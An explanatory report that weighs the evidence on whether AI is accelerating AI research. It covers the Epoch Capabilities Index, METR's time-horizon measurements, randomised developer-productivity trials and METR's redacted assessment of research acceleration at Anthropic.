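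Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. AI research depends on knowledge that people have never written down, such as how to choose a promising project or run a huge computing cluster. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work, he expects companies would need months of recordings, fail at the first attempt and then take longer to learn to use the material. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already has trouble finding enough experts. For example, designing tasks that teach models to resist attacks requires skilled attackers, and few are available to hire.

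Reed expects these problems to stretch an explosion over several more years but not prevent it. They would also affect some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *narrow* acceleration, in which AI gets better and better at improving software while abilities that need real-world data advance slowly. The feedback loop could then sustain itself without much effect on the wider economy.

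### Tasks that resist automation

AI can speed up some parts of research without helping much with the rest. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, a system's computation is split between two processes, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Progress surges while that process improves, then stalls because the other needs as much computation as before. Progress can also stall as a method nears its limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

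Such surges could look like the start of an explosion. Models already tend to beat people on optimisation problems that take people 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Evidence on their research judgement is mixed. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found that AI systems lacked both good judgement and the ability to carry out ideas.

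Davidson and three other researchers, including Cunningham's co-author Basil Halperin, have shown mathematically that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

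### Long training runs

If software progress were ten times faster than it is today, efficiency would double about every two weeks, based on Chan and colleagues' figures. By the end of a three-month training run, the methods used at its start would be about 100 times less efficient than the latest ones.

Forethought replies that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so companies could keep shortening their runs. A two-week run on the same chips would use about a seventh of the training compute. If software and training compute are interchangeable, the loss equals about 2.7 doublings of software, or between five and six weeks of progress at the faster pace. A company would lose this progress only once and could then train a new model every two weeks. The loss would be larger if the best software improvements work only in large runs.

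Companies can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go, and they know of no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training runs could limit progress.

### Which company data would narrow the range

Much of the missing evidence exists only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that the companies could make and publish, several of which bear directly on the disagreements about *r*:

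- **Training compute of models released since 2024.** This would show how fast software has improved, and so which row of the table above is closest to the truth.
- **Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems.** There is no public data on the last of these, which would help to explain why budgets and surveys give such different results.
- **The effect of a better model on research output.** A company could give the new model to randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with that of teams using the old one.
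- **The share of technical advances that AI systems produce.** This would measure AI's contribution more directly than engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

A company could measure how much its researchers depend on computing power by giving different teams random amounts of it. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report measures like these in a standard form to officials and independent auditors.

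Ho and Whitfill would also like experiments on how much software progress comes from better data and on whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second kind would need the most computing power, because testing a method at the frontier takes as much as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

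## Measured trends in AI capabilities

AI companies publish few internal measurements of their research, but outside organisations test the models they release. These tests show roughly whether progress has stalled, held steady or sped up. A stall would support the cycle hypothesis, because earlier winters followed methods that stopped improving. An intelligence explosion would eventually have to appear as progress that keeps accelerating. Two public series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons, are long enough to be useful.

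### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor record of progress over several years. As Epoch AI explains, two models of different ability may both score 0 per cent or both score 100 per cent, so a benchmark can separate models only while their scores are in between. Most benchmarks *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. The curve for each benchmark therefore flattens even if models keep improving.

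The ECI gets around this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the links. If the same models score about 80 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on another, the second test is harder. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the first test with a model that took only the second. A logistic curve connects each model's index value to its expected score on each benchmark:

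expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (ECI − *D*)))

*D* is the benchmark's difficulty (the index value at which a model would score 50 per cent), and *s* is the steepness of the curve. On a steep curve, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

For example, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch found that GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of about 139, scored 8 per cent, and GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, scored 19 per cent. A curve through these two points has an *s* of about 0.3 and a *D* of about 147, and climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over about 14 index points. Two results are too few for a reliable fit, but the best models now gain roughly 14 points in a year, which helps to explain why even hard benchmarks don't stay useful for long.

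The index's unit is arbitrary, so a one-point gain at the top of the scale does not necessarily matter as much in practice as one at the bottom. Each point takes the same percentage increase in training compute or software efficiency, so a straight line on the index reflects exponential growth in these inputs.

### The index since 2024

Epoch found that the best available score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about eight before. A later Epoch analysis found that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without this kind of reasoning was six points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year.

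These figures rule out a general stall on the tests in the index. If progress had stopped with GPT-5, the best score would still be around 150. It is 17 points higher, a gap several times larger than the usual measurement error. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1, an early reasoning model, runs from 141 to 144. The figures also don't show a second speed-up, since an error of two points at each end would be enough to turn 14 points a year into 16.

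People did not notice the change in 2024 at the time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the faster trend began when many were claiming that *pretraining*, a model's initial training on large amounts of data, was hitting a wall. The impression that a method has stopped producing gains, which matters a lot to investors, can evidently be wrong even when the models are public.

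### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit than the ECI. METR first asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the time people need, which amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

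Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent reliability and one hour at 80 per cent. METR's corrected figure for the first is about 12 hours. Todd's two figures imply a *b* of about 0.53. On that curve the model would complete about 66 per cent of four-hour tasks and 41 per cent of 28-hour tasks, so a model with a 14-hour horizon can't be trusted with every shorter task. The 14 hours refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works.

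To get a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The result depends heavily on where the line starts. In the January 2026 table of METR (2026), the figures are:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
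| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A single trend line through the whole period averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones. The line that starts in 2024 describes the recent pace better, but it is based on fewer models, and choosing a starting date because growth looks faster after it tends to exaggerate the change. Most later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months than three.

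The January table used a new set of 228 tasks instead of the previous 170, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had never been close to the frontier. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

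### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists approximate horizons for several well-known models. The last column below works out the average doubling time between each model and the one before it:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
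| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could be a statistical artefact. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time would be about eight months at the bottom of that range and about six weeks at the top.

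The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. If a model completes half of the 31 longest tasks, chance alone could move that result by about 18 percentage points in either direction. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, 18 points corresponds to about a fourfold change in the horizon. METR's estimate also uses the shorter tasks, but if the model completes most of them, they provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

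METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and reported the result for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, only as "at least 16 hours". Todd guessed about 40 hours from the model's results on other tests, though the longest task in the set takes about 30. An estimate beyond the longest task depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so the original series cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down after early 2026.

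The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each as exactly known, although some come from very few people and METR had to estimate the times for tasks where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

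The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would be too short by ordinary standards, and the chart would understate both the newest models' horizons and the rate of progress.

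Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Measured by difficulty, the recent speed-up looks larger, because the gain from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months even though most of it fell within the easier range, while the gains of the next 14 months, up to Opus 4.6, were on harder tasks.

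### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that partly address the shortage of long tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. METR still compared models with people on a large set of tasks, but it added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

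Models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's employees considered useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

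The added tasks are further evidence against a stall by late 2026, at least in work where success is easy to check. They don't remove the measurement problem, because estimated human times are less reliable than measured ones. The results on judgement are harder to interpret because they describe one moment and don't show whether models are improving. Models that are nearly good enough and models that are hopeless would also both score zero useful evaluations, which is the weakness Epoch describes at the bottom of any benchmark.

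Even so, the gap matters for the tipping-point hypothesis. Designing useful evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, and in most models an explosion begins when AI can do all of that research. If judgement improves much more slowly than programming, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the time horizons suggest.

### A forecast that turned out too low

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks their progress on hacking tasks. In a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reported results above the trend it had expected. It also calculated that METR's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was doubling every 4.2 months.

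AISI's result is a better test than a turning point found in old data, because AISI set its expectation before the new models arrived. An analyst who searches a chart for a turning point will often find one by chance. But AISI's result covers only hacking, where success is usually obvious, as in programming and mathematics, because an attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. A forecast can also be too low simply because the older data behind it came from a slower period.

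### What the tests leave out

Flawed questions can make progress look slower than it is. If a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model will score only 90 per cent, and later models will seem to have stopped improving. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after errors had turned up in 42 per cent of the problems.

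Other flaws make progress look faster than it is. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training, which raises scores without any gain in ability. An index built from many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one flawed benchmark but cannot remove a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

The most important shared bias comes from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmark designers also prefer such tasks. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures and found one in three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, a setting that companies had not focused on in training. Epoch doesn't treat this as proof that the speed-up was narrow, because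 it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little data to detect a moderate change.

Results from real work also suggest that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can handle. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that employees gave to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR expected a gap, since an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders it timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

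A constant gap between the benchmark and real-task horizons would not affect the growth rate, because both would rise together. Naam finds, however, that the gap widened between June and October 2026, as OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If this continues, benchmarks will increasingly overstate how much AI helps with research. But five months is a short period, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting better quickly.

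### Telling the curves apart

Even with perfect tests, trends that later diverge can look nearly the same at first. The early part of an S-curve, for example, is very hard to tell from exponential growth. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and begins by doubling every four months, but can never exceed 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. After 16 months it will be 14.6 hours, compared with 16 hours if there were no ceiling. After two years it will be 46 hours instead of 64. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contained all four of these numbers. The curves clearly separate only in the third year, and by the end of that year the horizon is 122 hours instead of 512.

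The ECI and METR's time horizons are therefore good evidence that progress had not stalled by late 2026, but much weaker evidence that it won't stall in the next year or two. Earlier AI methods probably each looked healthy for most of their rise too.

The start of an explosion is just as hard to recognise. Two invented series illustrate this. In the first, capability doubles every seven months for 28 months, and every four months thereafter because of a single improvement in method. In the second, the first doubling takes 7.84 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. This is the kind of self-accelerating growth that the growth equation produces when *r* is above 1.

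| Months since the start | Doublings with one bend | Doublings with self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 48 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 60 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 72 | 15.0 | 23.8 |

For the first four years, the two series differ by at most a quarter of a doubling, far less than the error in a single measurement of a recent model. Two years later, the second series is more than 400 times as high as the first, and it would reach infinity in month 78 if nothing intervened.

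The real record since 2023 looks much like the first four years of this table. It fits a single bend in 2024, as Epoch describes it, and the roughly constant slope of the ECI since then slightly favours that reading. But mild self-acceleration would be hard to exclude with two years of data. A longer series would help more than more frequent measurements, because models released a few weeks apart often share the same initial training and so are not independent evidence.

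### Possible causes of a speed-up

Claude Mythos Preview shows how difficult it is to explain even a visible jump. It appeared in the spring of 2026, only two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities the gain was worth about six months of progress at the earlier pace. Todd considers four explanations:

- It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up after lagging behind its competitors.
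- Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. The company could not keep making increases of that size.
- Models may be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company's progress tripled.

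Todd thinks the first two are the most plausible. He rejects the fourth as the main cause, because the reported gains in researchers' productivity are too small to triple the pace of progress.

The third explanation would bend METR's curve upward even without feedback. On this view, a system that can reliably complete a project lasting several weeks already has most of the skills needed for one lasting several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature alone may still be unable to plan and lead a project with a million lines of code. If longer tasks call for different skills, growth in the time horizon could slow once models have mastered the shorter ones.

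Later results on the public index gave some support to the more cautious explanations. Outside estimates put Mythos's ECI at about 161, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 five months later, both close to the existing trend. If a company starts behind its competitors, its scores can jump without moving the industry's best score off trend.

A steeper trend line in AI capabilities would look the same whether a company had bought more chips, found a better training method or handed more of its research to AI. To separate these causes, researchers need to know what went into each model as well as how it scored. METR attempted this with confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

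## Experiments and observations of AI speeding up research

Experiments that randomly assign when people may use AI are the clearest way to separate its effect on research from the effects of money, chips and better methods. METR has run two such trials with programmers, and programming is a large part of AI research. Evidence about the research itself is less controlled and comes from case studies, an outside assessment of one company's confidential data, and figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

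### METR's randomised trials

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In METR's trial, developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. IBM's article about the trial, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, reports that they had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and even afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that METR could not yet explain why the developers' impressions differed from the results. Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial, thought people kept asking the AI for a complete solution, even when it was unlikely to work, because they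 enjoyed that more than solving the problem themselves.

Applying the 19 per cent figure to today's tools, or to people working on unfamiliar code, would be a mistake. But the developers' misjudgement still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The last column below converts the change in time into a change in speed:

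| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 times |
| Later trial, returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 times |
| Later trial, new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 times |

Both of the later confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

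One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64 per cent. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the experiment, it will show no saving.

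The real bias is probably smaller, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the missing people include some of the most enthusiastic users of AI. Time was also hard to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

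METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to join. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, doubts that anyone can still design an effective controlled experiment when everyone uses AI. He also points out that the trials measured individuals completing single tasks, not teams working on commercial software.

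### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects rather than programming alone. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

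Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. A system that succeeded half the time would fail both projects 25 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded three times in four would fail both about 6 per cent of the time. The judges also had their own answers to the same questions. But the pattern fits METR's later finding that models are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at designing useful evaluations.

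The case studies don't rule out a large speedup in research. If agents can do the engineering, a researcher can supply the judgement and try more ideas in the same time. Finding out whether this is happening requires studying a company where researchers work with AI every day.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

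METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. METR did not test them but had their scores. Without these models, Anthropic's record could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay by thezvi that largely accepts METR's conclusions, concedes that this was a valid reading of the public models but argues that the newer results contradict it. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for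 Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The acceleration also depends on how the index converts benchmark scores into ability. If the hardest questions on a benchmark are much harder than the rest, a small rise in score near the top represents a large gain in ability. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

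The acceleration is 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's true growth rate before October 2025 was 36 per cent higher than the index shows, its acceleration would also be 1.4 times. The steady slope of the public index is another reason to suspect that Anthropic was partly catching up.

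METR also drew on interviews and internal research data for its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far it extends to more complex work.

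These conclusions surprised some specialists. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. It is somewhat reassuring that METR's researchers had to change their minds rather than simply confirming what they already believed.

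### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the unusually large increase in compute that Todd suggested as the cause of the Mythos jump cannot explain the longer trend. METR guesses that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

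A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an excess of 0.9. If the effects of different causes add up, AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. If the effects multiply instead, the answer is 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7. The same addition with other plausible values gives:

| Current pace compared with the old one | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
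|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 3.0 times |

The evidence for the 80 per cent figure is much weaker than the evidence that progress sped up. METR had no similar company without AI to compare against, and ruling out training compute leaves other possible causes. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

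The timing also raises a difficulty, because METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI's contribution must therefore have grown relative to the other causes, which is quite possible because the models improved a great deal over the following year. Still, a feedback loop should raise the growth rate again each time the researchers' own models improve, so a single change in trend is not evidence of one. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, but outsiders cannot judge from the published evidence how strong those signs are.

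AI could plausibly speed up research by making ideas quicker to test. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff mostly described AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might soon change.

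METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration, and found no significant shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in that conclusion because its view of these limits changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Its findings suggest that AI is speeding up AI development, but not that this feedback loop can sustain itself.

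### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

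METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, though thezvi takes METR to be implying that this material strengthens the case for acceleration. Because the material is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, more than METR says is ideal.

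Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could help other companies go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks".

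Other circumstances limit the assessment's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. These circumstances do not show that the estimate is wrong, but they make a second assessment, preferably at another company, more valuable.

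### Whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR also read the private version of that report, which was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two times. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic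 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models available on 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. After the review appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said she thought Anthropic had already passed the level of "dramatic acceleration" described in its safety policy.

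Part of the disagreement may come from the use of different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while the August report compares it with what the pace would be now without AI. In the calculation with 1.9 and 80 per cent, causes other than the added AI help contribute 0.18, so without that help the company would now be working at 1.18 times its old pace. The added help therefore makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 divided by 1.18). Anthropic could be progressing nearly twice as fast as before without AI having doubled its speed.

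The factor of 1.6 is relative to the period between March 2024 and October 2025, when researchers already used some AI. Removing AI completely would therefore slow research more than removing only the help added since then. If AI had already made research 10 per cent faster in that period, the factor relative to having no AI would be nearly 1.8. The inputs are so uncertain that nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic's factor is above or below two.

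### Counting automated work

AI companies also measure how much of their work AI does. Anthropic says AI chatbots first wrote short pieces of code, then agents edited whole files, and agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In September 2026 the company said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

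The benchmark index is partly an outside measure, but the 26 per cent share of work led by Claude depends on what counts as leading a project. Projects led by Claude may also be easier than those led by people. And the share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If AI finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. A much larger speed-up requires AI to help with work that people still lead, which the 26 per cent figure leaves out.

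Todd extrapolates the same series and finds that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend is steep, but the remaining work may be harder than the work Claude took over first, because companies have good reason to start by automating the easiest tasks.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as essentially flat.

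Naam's reading and METR's assessment concern different companies and different kinds of help, so they don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's figures show what agents can complete when employees hand them a task, while METR found that people at Anthropic gained mostly by working with AI. An agent that needs several corrections in an afternoon may count as a failure, or as a success with intervention, and still save its user a day. Flat success rates are therefore evidence against rapid progress towards full automation, but weaker evidence against a speed-up in research.

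### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from this figure that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). He says that others at METR disagree.

A simple model shows how such an argument works. Suppose research output depends on coding and on all other work, and coding has a weight of α:

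output = code^α × other work^(1 − α)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^α, where α is the weight on code. That factor is about 2.8 with a weight of one-half, 2 with one-third, and about 1.5 with one-fifth. The conclusion therefore depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. It also holds only if a line of code written today is worth as much as one written before 2025. AI systems may write more lines for the same job, or people may merge code they would once have considered unnecessary.

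Readers of Kwa discussed a stricter model in which every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Someone who used to spend half their time on each could at most double their output, and therefore their useful code, even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold increase in code would mean that much of the extra code was wasted or that the model was wrong.

Another reader described a middle possibility from product development. AI made ideas easier to test, but the tester found good ones about as often as before. Each extra test still has some value, but eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries.

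### Why individual gains shrink across a company

The largest reported gains come from Anthropic's employees. In October 2026, their average estimate in informal emoji polls on Slack was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. An earlier system card had reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to the forum writer wunan, who suspected that even these numbers were inflated.

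METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and its earlier work gives some reasons. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the lack of detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that risk was low, so the weakness of such surveys is a problem for people on both sides.

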